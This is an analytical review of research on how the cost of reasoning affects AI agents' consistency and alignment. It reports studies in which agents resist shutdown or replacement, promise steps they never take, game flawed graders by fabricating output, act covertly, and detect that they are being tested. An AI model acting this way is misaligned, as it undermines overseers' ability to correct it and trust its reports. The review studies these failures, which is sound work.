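One of the "Hot Mess" paper's co-authors, commenting on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Another, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, apologised for a hastily written blog post but defended the paper, replying that the measure describes what kind of errors a model makes, not how many. He agreed that incoherence has a complex relationship with model size, but considered its relationship with task length extremely robust. The revised blog post describes the link between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent.

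The one-test table supports RobertM on the choice of word, since improving a model's pass rate raises its incoherence score. But it also supports Sohl-Dickstein's view that the measure is informative. Harder tasks have lower pass rates, which alone would tend to lower incoherence on the coding tasks. But incoherence rose on the longer tasks, so a larger share of the failures there were on tests that the model could pass on another attempt.

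### Whether long reasoning causes inconsistency

Stopping earlier should help if long reasoning makes answers inconsistent, but it may not if models just reason longer when they are struggling. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that comparing attempts at the same question doesn't show which explanation is right. Many questions may have only one or two answers that a short argument can plausibly support, but several that a long argument can. The questions themselves would then make longer attempts vary more, whichever model was answering.

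Other studies also suggest that length is partly a sign of difficulty. *MolecularIQ* (2026) reports that in tests of chemical reasoning, failed answers were much longer than successful ones, and interprets this as models struggling. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares attempts of different lengths at the same question. Accuracy varied little with length on questions the model almost always or almost never got right. On questions it sometimes got right, accuracy was highest when an attempt was about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter, and fell for much shorter or longer attempts.

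Deliberately changing the length of a model's reasoning is a better test of whether length causes incoherence. If it did, raising the reasoning effort should have increased incoherence, but in most models incoherence fell slightly. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets also help models notice and correct mistakes, which could hide a harmful effect of length. They cite an earlier experiment in which inserting the word "Wait" to prolong a model's reasoning made its answers more varied, though models may not reason that way naturally. The evidence therefore supports treating unusual length as a warning sign, but it doesn't show that a shorter limit would make a model more consistent.

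*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes a different objection, that the paper does not separate three ways an agent can fail. The agent might lose track of important information during a long run, fail to look for information it needed, or understand the situation and still choose badly. Only the failure to look for information is clearly a case of stopping too soon. The post proposes repeating failed runs with the missing information restored just before the decision, or with an explicit prompt to investigate, but reports no such tests.

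### How much agents vary between runs

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models on research and customer-service tasks, five times per task. They scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. All the models scored low, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to do a task. The amount of computation also varied widely between runs, especially on the research tasks.

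*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested how much of this variation comes from random sampling. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at zero the model picks the most likely one. The table gives the average number of different action sequences in five runs on the same question, for 20 questions that required looking up facts.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
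|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Claude and Gemini took the same actions every time at temperature zero, so their variation at 0.7 came from sampling. Accuracy was about the same at both settings. Something besides sampling caused variation in Llama's actions and, to a lesser extent, GPT-5's.

Rounding is one likely cause. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a computer's result for a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the other requests the machine is processing. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect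 for a small reasoning model that always took the most likely token. On competition mathematics, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 9% across hardware set-ups with a common 16-bit number format, and almost none with 32-bit numbers. The length of its responses also varied considerably in the 16-bit format, so rounding can change where a model stops thinking.

How unpredictable an agent looks depends on which parts of its runs are compared. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) recorded 1,140 runs of six models on office tasks such as scheduling meetings, with simulated tools that always gave the same output for the same input. On a scale from 0 to 1, the order in which agents used the tools had an average similarity of 0.87, and the details they entered had an average of 0.69. Their final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Differences in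 the choice and order of tools predicted failure, but differences in the details did not. The shop's owner therefore needn't worry if her agent words its report differently each time, but she should worry if it sometimes skips the tests before deployment.

Consistent agents can be a concern too. In ten runs per question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent and most accurate of the four main models Mehta tested. Yet on 61% of the questions it usually got wrong, it followed at most two different sequences of actions, compared with 25% for Llama. Some of the answers marked wrong were correct but worded differently from the answer key. Even so, this is some evidence that a capable model's failures are not mostly erratic, at least on short tasks.

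### What happens when the budget changes

Sharp shifts like those of the share-price agents are harder to find in language models, partly because changing the requested budget may barely change how much a model thinks. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on school mathematics problems when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024, with about the same accuracy. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that effort settings changed the length of reasoning only modestly, far less than the choice of task did.

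A higher effort setting can change individual decisions without changing the overall score. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs at two effort levels. The higher level used about four times as many reasoning tokens and raised the cost from $7.07 to $28.61. Ten verdicts changed, but the changes cancelled out, so the model agreed with the reference grades 84% of the time at both levels. For the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, however, raising the effort from the lowest level to a very high one increased agreement from 72% to 84%.

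The change in effort may not have caused the ten changed verdicts out of 200. Grading the same proofs twice at the same effort level might also have changed several, so the comparison needs a repeat run at each level. Testing for sudden shifts would also require raising the budget in many small steps instead of fourfold at once, with enough runs at each step to tell a shift from ordinary variation.

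Random sampling could also hide a sharp threshold. Suppose an agent misjudges the cost of a sample by a small random amount that differs each time. When the true cost is close to 0.05, the agent will sometimes stop after one sample and sometimes continue. Averaged over many runs, its behaviour will change gradually as the cost rises, even though each run follows a rule with a sharp threshold. An observer would see variation between runs, but the underlying cause would be the agent's sensitivity to cost.

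### How much of this the regress explains

The experiments with temperature and number formats are the best evidence about the regress because both settings are unrelated to it. Switching a reasoning model from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers almost eliminates the variation in its accuracy, although it gives the model no better justification for stopping. Claude and Gemini repeated their actions exactly at temperature zero without solving the problem of how long to think. Most of the variation between identical runs therefore seems to come from sampling and rounding, without any need for the regress.

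That randomness has more influence on difficult or vague tasks. When a model scores two answers about equally, a small disturbance can decide which one it gives. In Yagubyan's tests, the similarity of the details that agents entered fell from 0.72 on clear tasks to 0.52 on deliberately ambiguous ones, such as a request to help prepare for tomorrow's meetings. The ambiguous instructions allowed several actions, and even a perfect stopping rule would not have revealed which one the user wanted. Qwen3-8B's failure to keep to a requested length is more likely due to weak training than to ambiguity, since the prompt specified how much to think.

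The regress is a more plausible explanation of why agents with the same goals stop at different points. Without a final calculation that every rational agent would accept, designers and training processes can produce different stopping rules, and the agents may then act differently. But each agent can be perfectly regular once its rule is fixed.

A direct test would compare an agent that decides how long to think with a copy given a fixed amount of thinking. Both would think the same amount on average and have the same sources of randomness. If deciding when to stop makes behaviour less predictable, the first agent should vary more between runs or react more sharply to small changes in the penalty for thinking. None of these studies makes that comparison. Hägele and colleagues come closest by varying the model's effort setting, but the model still chooses when to stop at every setting.

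## Whether limited thinking makes an agent misaligned

Here, an agent is misaligned if it systematically acts against what its principals, the people or organisations it works for, want. Mistakes alone don't make an agent misaligned, because every limited agent makes them. Nor does predictability determine whether an agent is harmful, since a perfectly regular agent can do damage every time it runs. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) similarly distinguishes a model with the wrong values from one that reasons badly about how to serve the right ones. For example, a coding agent that sometimes misses a bug reasons badly, while one that hides bugs from the shop's owner to get a better rating is misaligned.

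Costly thinking might lead to misalignment in several ways. An agent might never stop checking its work, or it might ignore the people its haste harms. Training might teach it to stop thinking at whatever point a faulty score rewards, or it might behave worse the longer it thinks. To test whether the regress is responsible, suppose the agent instantly received, for free, the exact answer to how long it should think, given its own goal and the costs it counts, so that it faced no regress. If it would still act against its principals, the fault lies in the goal or the costs.

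### Checking that never ends

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a failure he called "infrastructure profusion", in which an agent turns more and more of the world into equipment for a modest goal. An AI system that has to make a million paperclips can never be completely sure that it has made them, so it has a reason to keep counting and inspecting them, and to acquire more computers and materials to do so. Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a capable agent "drives" to gather resources and protect itself, because both help it succeed. The idea that agents with very different goals tend to want the same means is called instrumental convergence, and *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) traces it to these two writers.

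The argument about checking runs as follows.

1. The agent is never certain that it has succeeded.
2. Another check always makes an unnoticed failure slightly less likely.
3. Nothing in the agent's goal counts against another check.
4. So the agent always checks again, and it acquires whatever lets it do so.

The third premise no longer holds when thinking has a cost. Suppose the coding agent's patch has a 10% chance of being faulty, and each check halves the remaining chance because the agent fixes whatever it finds. For a patch worth $100, the first check is worth $5, the second $2.50 and the third $1.25. If a check costs $2, the agent stops after two. The table gives the number of worthwhile checks for other cases. In the last column, the chance of a fault falls more slowly, to a half, a third and a quarter of its original level after one, two and three checks.

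| Cost of a check | $100 patch, doubt halves | $100 million patch, doubt halves | $100 million patch, doubt falls slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| 1 cent | 9 | 29 | 31,622 |
| $2 | 2 | 22 | 2,235 |

Even a tiny cost per check limits the agent to a finite number of checks. At $2 each, the most it would make cost about $4,500 in total, which is reasonable for something worth $100 million. But the agent would check far too much if success had an absurdly high value in its goal compared with everything else.

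An agent that bears a cost for thinking still has an incentive to acquire resources. If it could get a machine that cut the cost of a check from $2 to 1 cent, its net gain on each $100 patch would rise from $3.50 to about $9.90, so it would pay up to $6.40 a patch for the machine. If it could take the machine without paying, it would have a reason to do so unless its goal counted the owner's loss. To prevent this, the cost has to cover everything the checking uses, including what belongs to other people.

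Current agents check too much. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) associates excessive reasoning with more tool calls and exhausted token limits, without a matching improvement in results. These agents wasted the resources they had but didn't seek more. *The Troy Moment* (2026) argues that persistence can lead to something worse than waste, because an agent that keeps trying after it has run out of legitimate ways to succeed may start looking for loopholes.

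There is also evidence that agents hold on to resources. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated human leaves an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or hand its work to a replacement. The agents resisted or stalled in 26.4% of runs overall, and in 69% of runs where the decision was whether to give up access or computing power, the highest rate for any type of decision.

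This resistance fits Omohundro's prediction, but it may have little to do with survival. In one comparison, agents resisted a cost cut in 51% of runs when it would remove the agent and in 64% when it would remove an ordinary tool. They may have been protecting the task, or may just have thought the cut was unwise. The experiment also didn't test whether they wanted the resources for checking.

Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on the regress. An agent that loses nothing by checking would conclude that it should never stop, even if it could learn how many checks to run without having to think about it. An agent caught in the regress would never act, but that would give it a reason to acquire computers only if it expected them to get it out.

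### Harm to people the agent doesn't count

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on somebody outside a decision. An agent that ignores externalities can follow the marginal condition exactly and still think too little.

Suppose, as before, that thinking about a patch for T minutes is worth 100(1 − e^(−T/10)) dollars to the shop and costs the shop $2 a minute. A faulty patch can also charge customers twice, so the same thinking is worth another 300(1 − e^(−T/10)) dollars to them. An agent that considers only the shop's interests stops when 10e^(−T/10) = 2, after about 16 minutes, while one that also considers the customers' interests stops when 40e^(−T/10) = 2, after about 30 minutes.

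| | Agent counts only the shop | Agent counts everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of thinking | 16.1 | 30.0 |
| Net value to the shop ($) | 47.8 | 35.1 |
| Value to customers ($) | 240.0 | 285.0 |
| Total ($) | 287.8 | 320.1 |

Stopping at 16.1 minutes saves the shop about $13 but costs the customers $45. An agent that ignores the customers can also think too long. If thinking benefits only the shop and each minute of delay costs customers another $3, the best thinking time falls to 6.9 minutes.

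This agent is misaligned if its principal, the shop's owner, wants her customers protected. If she cares only about her own profit, the agent is doing what she wants, and any complaint about how it treats customers is against her. An agent aligned with its principal is therefore not necessarily safe for anyone else.

No experiment has tested this mechanism directly, but one comes close. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) measured how an instruction to pursue profit changed models' decisions. In a small follow-up, the instruction shifted o4-mini's results by about 20 percentage points at low and default reasoning effort, but by only 3 at high effort. The model also became less likely to play down the severity of a problem or fail to pass it on. More thinking seems to have helped o4-mini take account of something besides profit, which an agent that gave other people no weight could not do.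 The three models that had resisted the instruction in the main experiment resisted it at every effort level.

An agent that takes other people's interests into account may still defy its principal. When Zhang and colleagues had coding agents decide whether to uninstall themselves and delete their memory, the agents resisted in 10% of runs. That rose to 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.

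Here again, better calculation wouldn't fix the problem. Even if the agent that counts only the shop could work out its stopping time exactly and without effort, it would still stop at 16.1 minutes, because it leaves the customers out of its costs and benefits.

### When training rewards the wrong stopping point

A language model learns when to stop thinking from training, which favors whatever habits raise the training score. Suppose a trainer gives the coding agent 1 point if a patch passes the tests and subtracts 0.00001 for each token. Checking for side effects, such as deleted payment records, takes 500 tokens. If the tests don't cover side effects, each check lowers the score by 0.005 and never raises it. Training will tend to remove the habit of checking, even though the owner would gladly pay for the extra tokens.

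This is a form of reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. It often happens because an agent pursues exactly the objective it was given, which differs from what the designers meant. The coding agent can do this without looking for a loophole, just by skipping work that the score doesn't measure.

Training for reasoning does seem to increase this kind of behaviour. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, the model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of the missing article.

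They also compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of such behaviour was 32% to 170% higher afterwards in every pair. On average, it rose by 301% in coding settings and by 43% in the others. The models may have learned the behaviour from the training tasks, many of which were coding tasks. But part of the rise may be because some models found the harder settings too difficult to exploit before this training.

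The comparison doesn't show that a wrong penalty on thinking was the cause, since the training changed much else about the models. A better experiment would train copies of one model with the same flawed score but different penalties per token, then count how often each copy skipped checks that didn't affect the score.

Evidence for more extreme reward hacking is weaker. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates reward hacking as only "weakly plausible" based on the evidence. One study it reviews trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions, but in less than 1% of attempts and under artificial conditions.

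The regress plays a small part in this case. It keeps the trainer from finding a perfect penalty for thinking, so the agent could think a little too much or too little. But the agent's bias towards tests and away from payment records comes from the flawed score, not the penalty. Calculating perfectly how long to think would only help the agent maximize that score more efficiently.

### When more thinking makes conduct worse

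In Russell and Wefald's theory, thinking can take more time or other resources than it is worth, but if it took none, it would never make a decision worse on average. This assumes that each computation moves the agent's estimates towards the truth and that the agent has the right goal. More thinking can do harm if it biases the agent's estimates or makes the agent better at pursuing a wrong goal.

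Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models did worse as they reasoned for longer. They found no such effect on standard arithmetic tests, so they built their own tasks. In some experiments they requested a particular amount of reasoning, and in others they let the model choose, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length.

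In the simplest task, models read about two objects, such as an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant mathematical statements, and had to say how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and it improved with a larger requested reasoning budget when the distractions were snippets of Python code.

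In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. Showing it a few real students with their grades largely corrected this. On logic puzzles, when the models chose how long to reason, accuracy also fell as the reasoning got longer, and the longest answers contained a lot of second-guessing.

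These are failures of reasoning rather than misalignment, because nobody thinks a model miscounts fruit to serve a goal of its own. A test of self-preservation is more relevant to misalignment. It included questions such as how the model felt about developers unplugging it in favour of a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned more, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. Without reasoning, it tended to deny having any preference about being turned off. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often said it was reluctant to stop, though it also questioned whether the reluctance was real.

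The result was not general. Acceptance rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at about 71–72% for DeepSeek R1, while most other safety tests showed flat or noisy trends. The answers were also questionnaire choices, not actions. Gema and colleagues conclude that safety tests should cover the full range of reasoning lengths, which is sensible even if most models pass.

Migliarini and colleagues found the opposite trend with a test that doesn't ask a model about its wishes. They gave a model the scores of two AI systems and had it recommend one, first in the role of the system in use and then in the role of the proposed replacement. They measured how often it recommended itself both times, even though the scores were the same.

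| Model | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.6% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.6% | 33.2% |

The two Qwen3-30B figures come from separately trained versions, so training may explain part of the difference. It may also arise because models that reason at length detect that they are being tested. When the prompt stated that this was an evaluation, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B favoured itself in only 19.7% of cases, while the other version's rate barely changed.

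*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning first also made models recommend honesty more often in moral dilemmas. In a typical dilemma, your manager praises you for a colleague's work, and correcting the mistake would cost you a raise. For most models, longer reasoning helped more. Reasoning also helped Gemini 3 Flash, but the size of its reasoning budget hardly mattered.

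The arguments in the reasoning don't seem to explain the whole effect. From the reasoning alone, another model could identify 97% of the cases that would end in honest advice, but only 53% of those that would end in deception, which is about chance. Dishonest answers were also less stable. Rewording the question or sampling again often turned them into honest ones but seldom changed honest answers. Yuan and colleagues suggest that reasoning disturbs the model's first inclination, and that the model then more often settles on honesty. If so, longer reasoning would give worse results in a model whose harmful answers were the more stable ones.

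Training appears to affect misalignment more than the length of reasoning does. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), a small model trained to reason gave harmful answers 41.7% of the time when it reasoned at length and 1.9% of the time when it didn't. After training with an added safety penalty, it reasoned at length every time, but only 10% of its answers were harmful. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that reasoning effort had only a weak effect. All the models they tested at two effort levels exploited flawed scores more often overall at high effort, but the margins of error overlapped for half of them, and in at least one setting each model exploited the scores less often at high effort.

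In Gema and colleagues' experiment, Sonnet 4's answers changed when the researchers requested more reasoning, so we can explain the change without appealing to the agent's choice of when to stop. The regress could matter afterwards, because an agent has to think further to learn whether further thought will make it behave worse. But this is a problem only if the extra thought is harmful, which depends on what the model learned in training.

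### Reasoning about written rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company tried to make longer reasoning improve the conduct of its o-series models by giving them something to reason about.

1. Trainers first make a reasoning model helpful, using no safety data.
2. They show a model the safety rules that apply to a request, and it writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model, which also sees the rules, scores the results.
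3. The trainers remove the rules from the prompts and train the model on the best examples, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason about them without seeing them.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that follow the rules.

OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o at refusing harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards, and refused fewer harmless ones. The two models differed in many ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules.

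A later experiment gives better evidence because it compares the same models before and after training. OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a short list of principles before acting (*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025). The first principle forbade covert action and strategic deception. In more than 180 test environments unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

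In conversations that resembled ordinary use, the rate of deception fell by much less, from 31.4% to 14.2%. The training had also made models more aware of being tested. Covert actions became more common when researchers edited this awareness out of a model's reasoning and rarer when they added it. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

Tests on models from 2026 suggest that AI agents can behave well, but that some do so less consistently than others. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, Gemini 4 Argon resisted or stalled in 4% of runs and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 61%, although Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates. Much of the resistance counted for Haiku was handing the decision back to the human, which many principals would welcome. Telling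 agents that they were in an evaluation lowered resistance only from 68% to 60%. Neither source compares the same model at different amounts of reasoning, so they don't show whether today's models behave better when they think for longer.

Zhang and colleagues' results also give a reason not to judge an agent by its reasoning or promises. In 35% of the runs with resistance, the agent promised to take the requested step but never did.

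### Making thought expensive on purpose

If unlimited searching is dangerous, heavily penalizing an agent for thinking might make it safer. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, an online essay, develops this idea. An embedded agent's thinking is a physical process in the world it acts on, such as a program running on a chip, so its goal can take into account the effort of its own thinking. An agent with such a goal might settle for an adequate plan instead of searching for the most extreme one.

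The essay illustrates this with a slot machine. For a fee c, the machine prints a ticket with a random number between 0 and 1, and the player may cash in only the best ticket. If the best so far is u, the next one beats it with probability 1 − u, and by (1 − u)/2 on average. Another ticket is therefore worth (1 − u)²/2, and the player should stop once

u > 1 − √(2c)

At a fee of 0.02, the player accepts any ticket above 0.8. This is satisficing, but the player chooses the 0.8 threshold because it maximises the expected payoff minus the fees.

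Suppose now that the tickets are plans, and that the designers would hate the top one in a thousand, which involve things like taking over other people's computers. With a fee of 0.02, the agent accepts any plan in the top fifth, so it picks a hated one in 0.5% of searches. With a fee of 0.00005, it accepts only the top 1%, so it picks a hated one in 10% of searches. If searching is free, it continues until it finds one of the hated plans.

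A reader of the essay objected that the agent could build a copy of itself without the constraint. An agent that wants to think efficiently doesn't necessarily want its successors to. The same problem arises with delegation. Suppose the coding agent's goal subtracts $2 for each minute of its own thinking, but it can rent a helper that thinks equally well for 10 cents a minute. The agent nets $47.80 by thinking alone for 16.1 minutes, but $94.40 by renting the helper for 46 minutes. A higher charge makes the agent think less by itself, but also gives it a stronger reason to avoid the charge by delegating. At $5 a minute, the advantage of using the helper grows from about $47 to $79.

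The essay's author agrees that it may be impossible to specify a penalty on thinking that the agent can't avoid, but argues that an imperfect one could still help. The penalty applies until the agent finds a way around it, and the agent may accept an ordinary plan before then. In the slot-machine example, it would fail to find a way around the penalty in 99.5% of searches.

That protection becomes less reliable over many decisions. With a 0.5% chance of escape per decision, the chance of at least one escape is 39% after 100 decisions and 99% after 1,000. According to the essay, a partial escape also reduces the resources needed to think, which makes the next search more thorough and further escape more likely. The agent could therefore change suddenly from mild to extreme behaviour. The author doesn't expect a straightforward version of this approach to keep real agents mild, but thinks the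 general idea is worth exploring.

The essay also raises the more attractive possibility that an agent with a well-designed charge for computation might switch itself off once its task is nearly complete, because further computation may then lose more than it gains. This is the opposite of the drive for self-protection that Omohundro described. The charge would have to cover checking, helpers and successors, so this depends on solving the delegation problem first.

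Results from coding agents give limited support to the idea that an agent that thinks less will attempt less. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents tried to improve methods for training AI models. At the lowest reasoning effort, 8% of submissions changed the learning algorithm itself, and the rest made milder changes, such as adjusting budgets and settings. At the highest effort, 64% changed the algorithm. But agents that think less may still submit broken work, since 12 of the 19 failed submissions came from the two lowest effort levels.

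We can explain both the mildness and its failure without the regress. In the slot-machine example, the one-step rule is already the best policy, and the fee alone sets the standard. The agent delegates because its goal includes a charge for its own thinking but not for the thinking it causes elsewhere. A charge high enough to prevent extreme plans would also discourage caution. The coding agent would have less reason to search for a dangerous way to fix the payment code, but also less reason to check whether the ordinary way deletes the customers' records.
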